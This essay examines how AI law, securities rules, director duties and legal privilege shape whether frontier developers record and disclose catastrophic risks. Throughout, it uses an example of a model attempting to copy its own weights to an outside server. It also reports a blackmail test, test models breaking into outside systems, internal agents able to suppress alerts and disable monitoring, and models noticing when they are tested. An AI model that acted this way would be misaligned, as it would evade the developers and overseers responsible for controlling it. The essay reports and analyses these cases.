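The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, soon complained about this gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The group argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

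OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability. It had already admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to make it clearer. Midas answered that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model had led global benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

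The complaint is an allegation, which OpenAI denies, and the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The case still shows how a classification can create legal exposure. If OpenAI had rated the model below High, as its mixed evidence might have allowed, Midas could not have pointed to missing safeguards. The candid note about ambiguous wording also helped the critics, because Calvin could present it as an excuse.

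Midas complained again in September. OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI promised in this framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the older Preparedness Framework, but Midas says that framework does not assess loss of control.

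OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. Forlini found no clear reason for the missing tiers. Reluctance to trigger safeguards could explain them, as could poor coordination between two overlapping documents. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, stresses that the law lets companies choose their own rules and then holds them to those rules. A general counsel might therefore conclude that the next framework should promise less.

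### The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, which officials more often use to control goods such as advanced chips. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

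This could look like a punishment for candour. Anthropic had claimed that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could find severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, a claim that The Indian Express says alarmed regulators worldwide. When it released Fable 5, it also said that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round its safeguards. A company that had kept quiet about both might have attracted less attention.

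The available evidence points to a more specific cause. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak for Fable 5. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, says instead that officials found the jailbreak themselves.

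The government has not confirmed either version. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote on 1 July that Anthropic still hadn't been told the reason for the restrictions, and noted that they followed the Pentagon's supply-chain decision. The timing has led to suspicion of a political motive but does not establish one. Nothing public suggests that officials acted on an entry in Anthropic's internal records, and an empty risk register would not have stopped an outsider from testing the model.

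*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). The agreement therefore left Anthropic with more to record than before.

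This is the clearest documented commercial loss among these cases. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It had also spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with outside experts, including the US government. Anthropic used the records of this work to answer the accusation within hours, but that did not keep the model online. OpenAI faced similar but milder treatment when it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with officials.

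### Laws that require a record

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on AI catastrophes in 2024, saying that regulation had to rest on evidence and science. He then set up a working group, and Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes the group's report as the basis of SB 53. If lawmakers wait for evidence of harm before they regulate, they can't require anyone to record speculative risks of harms that have never happened.

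The EU's AI Act deals with the problem most directly. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks", and to document and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These match the four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

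Under the Code, a company must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, but the estimate may be qualitative. A safety team could therefore describe the self-copying danger in words and explain why it has no number, but it could not leave loss of control out of the assessment just because it lacked one. The company sends its full report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and publishes a summary only if this is needed to deal with the risk. If a model copied its own weights (the files that make it work) out of the company in a serious breach, the company would have to report it within five days.

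SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as a model evading its developer's control, so the self-copying entry describes the right kind of danger. It is much less certain that one ambiguous test result makes the risk "material", because the law sets no minimum probability. A cautious company would assume that it does, but a reluctant one could argue that a risk without an estimate isn't yet material.

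The largest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets round their oversight. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must say in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The confidential summaries for the state's emergency-services office cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, which leaves out worries that nobody has turned into an assessment.

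SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but the law excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. The result in the self-copying entry might fall under that exclusion. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a broader law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

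New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but generally allows companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Law | Does it reach a risk with no estimate? | Who reads the result? | Is it public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Yes, for the four named risks | The AI Office | Summary only, where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
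| California, SB 53 | Arguably, if it is "foreseeable and material" | The public and the emergency-services office | Frameworks and release reports are, with redactions; internal-use summaries and incident reports are not | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | The public and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

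Illinois's SB 315 is in the same group of state laws. Small differences in wording can determine whether a speculative risk is covered, so a company should check the enacted text for its definition of catastrophic risk, confidentiality rules and penalties.

The American penalties are small compared with the cost of the safeguards that an honest entry might trigger. Suppose a model would bring in $10 million a day, and new safeguards would delay it by three weeks. The delay puts up to $210 million of sales at risk, while a $1 million penalty equals less than two and a half hours of sales. If the model were the company's only product, its yearly turnover would be $3.65 billion and the largest possible EU fine about $110 million. That fine is at least comparable with the cost of the delay, although the company would also consider how likely regulators are to notice the omission.

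### Whether California's law discourages candour

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban is meant to stop companies from claiming to be safer than they are, but it may also make them say less. A company can avoid misleading statements about a danger by not mentioning it, and its lawyers may prefer that to relying on a judge's view of what was reasonable.

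Supporters of the law can reply that the largest developers have to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and that a penalty for lying makes these documents more useful. This is a good answer for the required documents, but not for interviews, blog posts or a researcher's conversation with a journalist, where silence is still allowed. The law also doesn't require any particular level of detail about a test like the one involving blackmail, so a company could comply with a short, bland summary.

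The ban also affects the internal record. The self-copying entry is probably not itself a public statement, but it could show that a reassuring system card was misleading, as it could under a state consumer law. A company can avoid the contradiction by changing the card or by never making the entry. The good-faith exception favours changing the card, because a company that can produce a record of its reasoning can more easily show that its statement was reasonable.

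So far SB 53 hasn't stopped OpenAI from disclosing weaknesses in its safety measures. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI admitted to weak internal monitoring, an ambiguous framework and six complete methods of defeating one of its safeguards. One company's disclosures can't show what others have left out, or what OpenAI might have added without the law.

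California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed on 16 November 2026, may test that openness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which, unlike SB 53, long predate concern about frontier AI.

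Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single out OpenAI.

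In the complaint, Bonta uses the findings OpenAI published to argue that its public promises about safety were deceptive, which the findings alone could not prove. He also objects to what OpenAI has withheld. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says that the attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions. A manager who reads the complaint may still conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

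## Keeping the risk record consistent with securities filings

A developer that sells shares to the public has to publish a list of its risks, so its lawyers can't advise it to say nothing. If the share price later falls, investors' lawyers will compare the published list with the internal AI risk record, looking for dangers the company knew about but left out or played down.

### What a company selling shares must disclose

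A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, the document investors receive. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a discussion of risk factors, the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. The SEC wants this section to be concise and discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. If the section runs to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. EU law is stricter and bars prospectuses from including risk factors that serve only as disclaimers.

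Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement, on the day it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove that anyone was dishonest or careless. Directors, the officers who sign the statement and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

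Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud, covers any misleading statement connected with the sale of shares, including statements in interviews and blog posts. It also applies to private companies. OpenAI does not plan to list until next year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, but the rule already covers private sales of its shares.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
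|---|---|---|
| Which statements does it cover? | The registration statement | Any statement connected with share sales |
| Must investors prove intent or recklessness? | No | Yes |
| Can they sue over silence alone? | Yes, if the rules required disclosure | No |
| Does the statutory protection for forecasts apply? | Not in an initial public offering | Usually, once the company is listed |

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that Macquarie, which owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel, had not told them how new international limits on sulphur threatened its business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another SEC rule required disclosure. They can still sue over a half-truth, which is a statement that misleads because of what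 it leaves out. Frontier developers will rarely be able to rely on pure silence, because most have already said a great deal about safety.

A 1995 statute shields forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, from private suits if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The statute doesn't cover initial public offerings, though judges may still give companies credit for specific warnings in those offerings. It also doesn't protect false accounts of past events, such as a safety test.

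### Whether an unknown chance of total loss is material

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to decide whether an event that may never happen is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. That case concerned merger talks, where both sides could at least argue about how likely the merger was.

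A tiny chance of losing everything is hard to place on this scale. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion and the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $1.5 million, which no investor would notice. At one in a hundred, it is $15 billion. The self-copying entry has no probability estimate, so the result of the test is unclear.

Extinction risk is also difficult to handle in securities filings. The blogger thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so a warning of extinction does little to help an investor choose between companies. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) suggests that good securities lawyers could call such a warning either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error.

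Securities law may require more disclosure about a smaller disaster that would ruin one company than about one that would ruin everyone. If a model escaped and shut down several hospitals, for example, the stock market would keep operating, and the developer's shareholders would lose far more than its competitors' shareholders. The developer's shareholders would clearly want to know about that risk beforehand.

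Evidence of a risk can be material without being conclusive. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received a small number of reports that users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports couldn't be material because they were not statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. But it added that bad reports are not automatically material, and that their source, content and context matter. A developer could use that qualification to defend leaving out one ambiguous test result, but it can't assume the result is immaterial just because it is inconclusive.

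### Warning that something "could" happen after it has

In March 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside app developers for about three years. Google fixed the bug, and its legal and policy staff then warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators and invite comparisons with Facebook, which was in the middle of a privacy scandal. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug and the memo that October.

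Investors sued, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the main part of their case proceed. It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that might happen when it already has, and that fixing the bug didn't make it immaterial. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The memo helped the investors because it suggested that executives knew about the bug and why they had kept quiet.

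The Facebook case went further. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook had learned of this by the end of 2015, but in its annual report for 2016 it warned only that such misuse could happen and could harm its business. Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because its business had not yet suffered. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the warning could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without a ruling. Facebook had already paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over similar wording.

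Both rulings came early in the litigation and decided only that the investors had alleged enough to continue. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighbouring states, has been more lenient, treating risk factors as statements about the future that reveal little about the present. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, where federal judges must follow the Ninth Circuit.

### Anthropic's prospectus

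Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Wang and Soni of Reuters read a draft in September and counted about 80 pages of risk factors, so the section grew before publication. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public.

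SpaceX owns xAI, which trains the Grok models, so it faces many of the same dangers as Anthropic, plus those of launching rockets. Its list of risks is shorter, but it may not have left anything out, because long lists are often repetitive. thezvi calls filings of this kind mostly repetitious boilerplate. But the content also seems to differ, since Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to give investors warnings this extreme. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic allocated up to 20% of the shares to individual investors, and probably few of them read all 69,800 words.

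thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". The published quotations support at least the point about wording. Anthropic writes that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". However, it presents this as a concern that people have raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. This wording lets Anthropic report the worry without committing itself to a view of how likely the catastrophe is.

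Anthropic's staff have been blunter. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade but thought the risk from current models was low. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's own estimate as 10% to 25%.

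State of AI predicted this difficulty before the filing became public. If Anthropic used Hubinger's language, it would give plaintiffs a signed concession, but if it used milder language, one of its own senior researchers would be contradicting the prospectus. State of AI expected the company to describe catastrophe mainly as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability, and Anthropic often did. For example, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

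The mild wording probably creates little legal risk for Anthropic as long as the blunt version is also public. Investors who could have read Hubinger's estimate in a newspaper will struggle to show that the company hid it from them. Anthropic could not use that defence for anything that appeared only in its internal risk record.

Anthropic was more specific about events that had already happened. It disclosed that four of its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after an error left the test environment connected to the internet. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also disclosed delaying a new model's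 training by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. These passages avoid the kind of wording that got Alphabet and Facebook into trouble.

Press accounts differ over whether Anthropic did the same for blackmail. IBTimes UK says the warning concerns future models and that Anthropic does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Mills and Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* both report that Anthropic acknowledged such behaviour in existing models, including its own. A purely hypothetical warning would have been risky under the Ninth Circuit's decisions, because Anthropic had published a blackmail test in 2025. But that test was so widely reported that investors could hardly claim they didn't know about it.

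Anthropic also admitted that it can't measure some of its risks well. Its models may notice when they are being tested, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Diario Popular reports that Anthropic's indicators of how fast AI is advancing lag behind events, so the company might not notice a major acceleration until after it happened. These public versions of "not estimable" suggest that a company can tell investors about a danger without putting a number on it.

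Anthropic's warnings about the end of humanity did not stop investors from buying its shares. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026), and the final price of $83 was above the expected range of $70 to $78. The offering raised about $81 billion, which Hürriyet Daily News calls the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading. A new and specific warning might do more damage, because buyers had already heard Anthropic talk about catastrophe for years.

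The offering also shows how large the liability could be. Under Section 11, an investor can generally recover the fall in a share's value from the purchase price or the offering price, whichever is lower. If a material omission caused Anthropic's shares to fall to $63, which is $20 below the offering price, each of the 980 million shares could support a claim of up to $20, or $19.6 billion in total. The maximum penalty under California's frontier AI law is $1 million, so investors may give a newly listed developer a much stronger reason to disclose a risk than AI regulators do.

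The SEC usually waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its staff's letters to the company. The letters to Anthropic could appear from mid-December 2026 and may show whether the staff asked the company to change its wording on catastrophic risk.

### Why a specific entry is harder to handle than a broad warning

A broad public warning is easy to write and protects the company, because investors who lose money can't easily claim they weren't told of the risk. A specific internal entry exposes the company, because it gives those investors' lawyers a detail that the warning left out. A company that considered only these two incentives would warn of many risks in its prospectus but record few of them in its risk register.

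Anthropic's sentence on existential risk already mentions AI systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized". A developer could therefore cover the danger of self-copying with the single word "replicated", but investors would learn nothing from it about the test result.

Suppose the developer's prospectus warns that its models "could attempt to evade our controls". If a model may already have made such an attempt, investors could compare the wording with Facebook's. A warning about escape would still be hypothetical, because no model has escaped. The company would reply, reasonably, that the test result was ambiguous, but that argument might not be enough to have the case dismissed early.

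The company could avoid most of this trouble by briefly disclosing that in an internal test a model tried to transfer its own files to an outside server, and that staff have not established why or agreed on a response. Investors would then have little to complain about, but reporters and injury lawyers could read the same disclosure. If the company didn't say that staff had yet to agree on a response, investors might assume it had fixed the problem.

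Under Section 11, courts judge the registration statement as of the day it takes effect. If the ambiguous result arrived a week before then, the company would have that week to decide whether to amend the prospectus.

A company can also get into legal trouble by stating a reassuring opinion, such as a belief that its safeguards are adequate. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. But the justices did not expect every document in the company's files to support the opinion, and gave the example of one junior lawyer whose doubts six senior colleagues did not share. One engineer's worry might be similar to that lawyer's doubts, but a senior manager owns the self-copying entry and has not resolved it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts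 Doomsday* describes a more cautious approach by Anthropic, which states that it makes judgement calls about which models are safe to release and may get them wrong.

Leaving the entry out of the register would not protect the company under Section 11, which makes it liable for omitting a material fact from its registration statement whether or not anyone recorded that fact in the register. Directors and banks would also have less evidence that they had investigated properly. A missing entry helps the company more in a fraud case, where investors have to prove what its managers knew.

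A listed company also cannot protect itself by keeping its safety staff away from the people who write its filings. SEC rules require companies to have procedures for getting important information to those people. In 2021 First American Financial, a property title insurer, paid a penalty of nearly half a million dollars for lacking such procedures. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but nobody had told the executives who were making public statements about it.

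Investors can also compare the record with a developer's public promises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". If a developer made such a promise and then deployed a model with an open entry like the one in the example, investors would quote the two together. A judge might still consider the promise too vague for investors to rely on.

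### What directors must keep track of

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the danger Anthropic describes is "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". Directors have a legal duty to monitor a company's central risks, which gives them a reason to keep written records. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or for knowingly ignoring the warnings of an existing system.

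*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for the bacterium well before then, but the board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for hearing about the results. A shareholder sued after obtaining board records that contained no sign the directors had discussed the tests. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed, largely because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

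In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. In both cases the lack of records helped the shareholders. A frontier developer's directors would struggle to argue that losing control of a model is not a central risk, particularly if they had signed a prospectus that called it a possible threat to humanity.

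To win a suit over this duty, shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness, and most of these suits fail. Delaware judges have also hesitated to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009, for example, one of them dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor its exposure to risky mortgages. Blue Bell and Boeing both had safety regulations to obey, while frontier developers had few until recently. California's frontier AI law now gives shareholders similar rules to cite.

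An engineer's entry in the risk register helps directors only if they hear about it. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly let shareholders inspect only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, so they might never see the register. Shareholder suits may still matter more at Anthropic than elsewhere, because outside shareholders can't outvote its founders, who, according to thezvi, hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

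If the self-copying entry reaches the board, the directors can't safely leave it at "none agreed", because ignoring a known warning is a breach of their duty. They don't have to find a solution. It would probably be enough for the minutes to show that they asked about the test result, approved money for a better test and set a date to discuss it again.

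## Keeping the analysis under legal privilege

A company that wants to keep a written analysis of a danger from future plaintiffs can have its lawyers commission it. The company then claims attorney-client privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. If the claim succeeded, a hospital suing over an escaped AI model, for example, would never read the analysis. Companies have used this arrangement for data breaches for years, but judges have often ordered them to hand over the reports.

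### How lawyers set up a privileged analysis

The company starts by asking its lawyers a legal question. For the self-copying entry, it might ask whether it must report the ambiguous test result under California's frontier AI law, or whether it would be liable if the model escaped. The lawyers, preferably from an outside firm, hire technical experts under a separate contract stating that the work is meant to help the lawyers answer that question. The experts report to the lawyers, who write their advice, mark it as privileged and send it only to the people who need it.

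The privilege can extend to experts under *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which an accountant at a tax law firm refused to tell a grand jury about his dealings with a client. A federal appeals court held that the privilege can cover an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs, much as an interpreter would. It doesn't cover an expert whose own advice the client wants. A security tester who explains the test logs to a lawyer could therefore be covered, but a tester whose real job is to fix the company's network could not, even if a law firm pays.

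In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees at any level tell the company's lawyers, if their superiors told them to do so to help the company get legal advice. Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned of possible bribes to foreign officials, and its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire about them. The tax authorities demanded the answers.

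The Court also said that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. The hospital's lawyers can't ask what the engineer told the general counsel, but they can ask whether a model tried to send its files to an outside server, and the engineer has to answer. The test logs are also discoverable, because nobody created them to get legal advice.

Work-product protection is a separate and narrower right to withhold material prepared because the company expected litigation. A judge can still order the company to produce the factual parts if the other side has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. The hospital might easily meet that condition if the developer had retired the model version it had tested, because nobody could repeat the test. Lawyers' own opinions get much stronger protection.

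To claim work-product protection, a company has to say that it expected litigation, and that expectation generally also obliges it to preserve relevant files. If it claims the protection for an analysis written in March, it will find it hard to justify deleting relevant files in April.

### Documents with more than one purpose

Most risk analyses help engineers as well as lawyers, and courts disagree about when privilege covers them. The D.C. Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, read the privilege broadly in a case about KBR, a military contractor. A former employee accused KBR of defrauding the government and asked for the reports of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that it had investigated because regulations and company policy required it to, not to get legal advice. The appeals court disagreed and held that legal advice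 only had to be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation.

In California and other western states, the Ninth Circuit asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose, though it has left open whether the test used in Washington, D.C. could apply in a close case. eDiscovery Law's *Privilege or Work Product Protections* describes the disagreement as about to go before the Supreme Court, which heard the case in January 2023 but dismissed it without a decision. A safety analysis written for both engineers and lawyers might therefore be privileged in Washington, D.C. but not in San Francisco.

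California's state courts look instead at the dominant purpose of the company's relationship with its lawyer. Federal judges normally apply the same rule if a suit involves only California claims, as the hospital's might. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the state's highest court protected an outside lawyer's entire opinion letter, including the parts that only reported facts, though Costco's opponents could still get those facts from other sources.

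In a copyright case over Meta's AI training, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that business advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged, but held that the privilege can still cover part of a document that deals mainly with business. On this basis, a developer could redact a column of legal advice from its risk register but would have to produce the columns on hazards, causes and owners.

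### Breach reports that companies had to produce

In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services. Mandiant's report on the breach went first to the lawyers, and then to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ruled that the work-product doctrine did not protect the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one even if nobody had sued.

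After hackers stole information about a client, a Chinese dissident, the law firm Clark Hill claimed privilege for a report on the breach by another company, Duff & Phelps. The firm said that Duff & Phelps had investigated for its outside lawyers, while its usual security contractor had investigated for business reasons. In 2021 the judge, James Boasberg, found that the evidence didn't support this account and ordered the firm to hand over the report. The report appeared to be the only full record of what had happened, it contained advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its own IT staff and the FBI.

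The case of Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, is closest to a speculative risk. In 2019 its lawyers hired the investigation firm Kroll to find out whether hackers had taken customers' card data. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered Rutter's to produce Kroll's report, partly because the company couldn't have expected a lawsuit over a breach when it didn't yet know whether a breach had occurred. A developer investigating the ambiguous self-copying result would have the same problem. A warning letter from state attorneys general would make it easier for the developer to prove that it expected a lawsuit.

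In 2015, Target mostly succeeded in keeping its lawyers' analysis of a data breach privileged. After hackers stole its customers' card details, the retailer had two teams from Verizon investigate separately, one for the card companies and one for its lawyers. A judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the lawyers' material, noting that the plaintiffs could get the facts from the investigation for the card companies. Target had kept a usable record outside the privilege, which Clark Hill apparently had not done.

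### Routine safety reviews

Some companies have asked courts to protect honest self-examination even when no lawyer was involved. They argue that people will stop criticising their own work if their criticism can be used against them. A few federal trial judges have accepted this "self-critical analysis" privilege, starting with a 1970 case about hospital staff who met to review a patient's death.

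In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce them. The court held that a privilege for self-critical analysis, if one exists, does not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. It reasoned that companies have good reasons to conduct such reviews anyway, including the wish to avoid lawsuits, and rarely expect the results to stay confidential.

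A standing risk register is almost exactly the kind of record the court had in mind, but the court's reasoning fits a cruise line better than a frontier developer. Accidents on ships are common enough that a company that stops looking for hazards will soon have to pay for one. A developer that stops looking for ways its models might cause a catastrophe may never have to pay, or may be unable to pay in full. A court might still reject the privilege, because the same facts strengthen the public's interest in seeing the record.

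### Risk registers and red-team reports

Privilege is hard to claim over a risk register, mainly because the company needs the register whether or not anybody sues. Engineers update it every week and use it to decide what to test. Making the general counsel its official owner wouldn't change how they use it, and a judge would probably see that it was still an engineering document.

Red-team reports vary more in whether privilege protects them. A red team attacks a model to find its weaknesses before others do. If the report helps managers decide whether to release the model, or supplies material for the system card, the report's purpose is mainly business. The company would have a better claim to privilege if its lawyers commissioned a separate set of attacks after a break-in to advise on likely lawsuits. Even then, the technical findings could lose that protection if the safety team had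 no other account of the weakness and had to use the lawyers' report to fix it.

Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes an order of 1 October 2025, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, about a spreadsheet of prompts and model outputs. OpenAI said its staff had compiled the spreadsheet on the advice of in-house lawyers, to help with copyright compliance. But it had no privilege label and no comments from a lawyer, and two entries that suggested contacting in-house counsel were not enough to make it privileged. Adding "check with legal" to the self-copying entry would therefore do little to protect it.

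OpenAI also withheld Slack messages about model safety and training. The court ordered it to produce most of them because they contained no legal advice. In some, employees talked about ignoring the lawyers' advice without saying what the advice was. OpenAI had set up one channel for legal questions at its general counsel's direction, but the court still assessed each message in it separately. The court protected messages that passed on legal advice, including advice about the risks of particular models. Favro suggests labelling a privileged document when it is created and adding a sentence that explains its legal purpose, but warns against labelling everything.

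### OpenAI's deleted books

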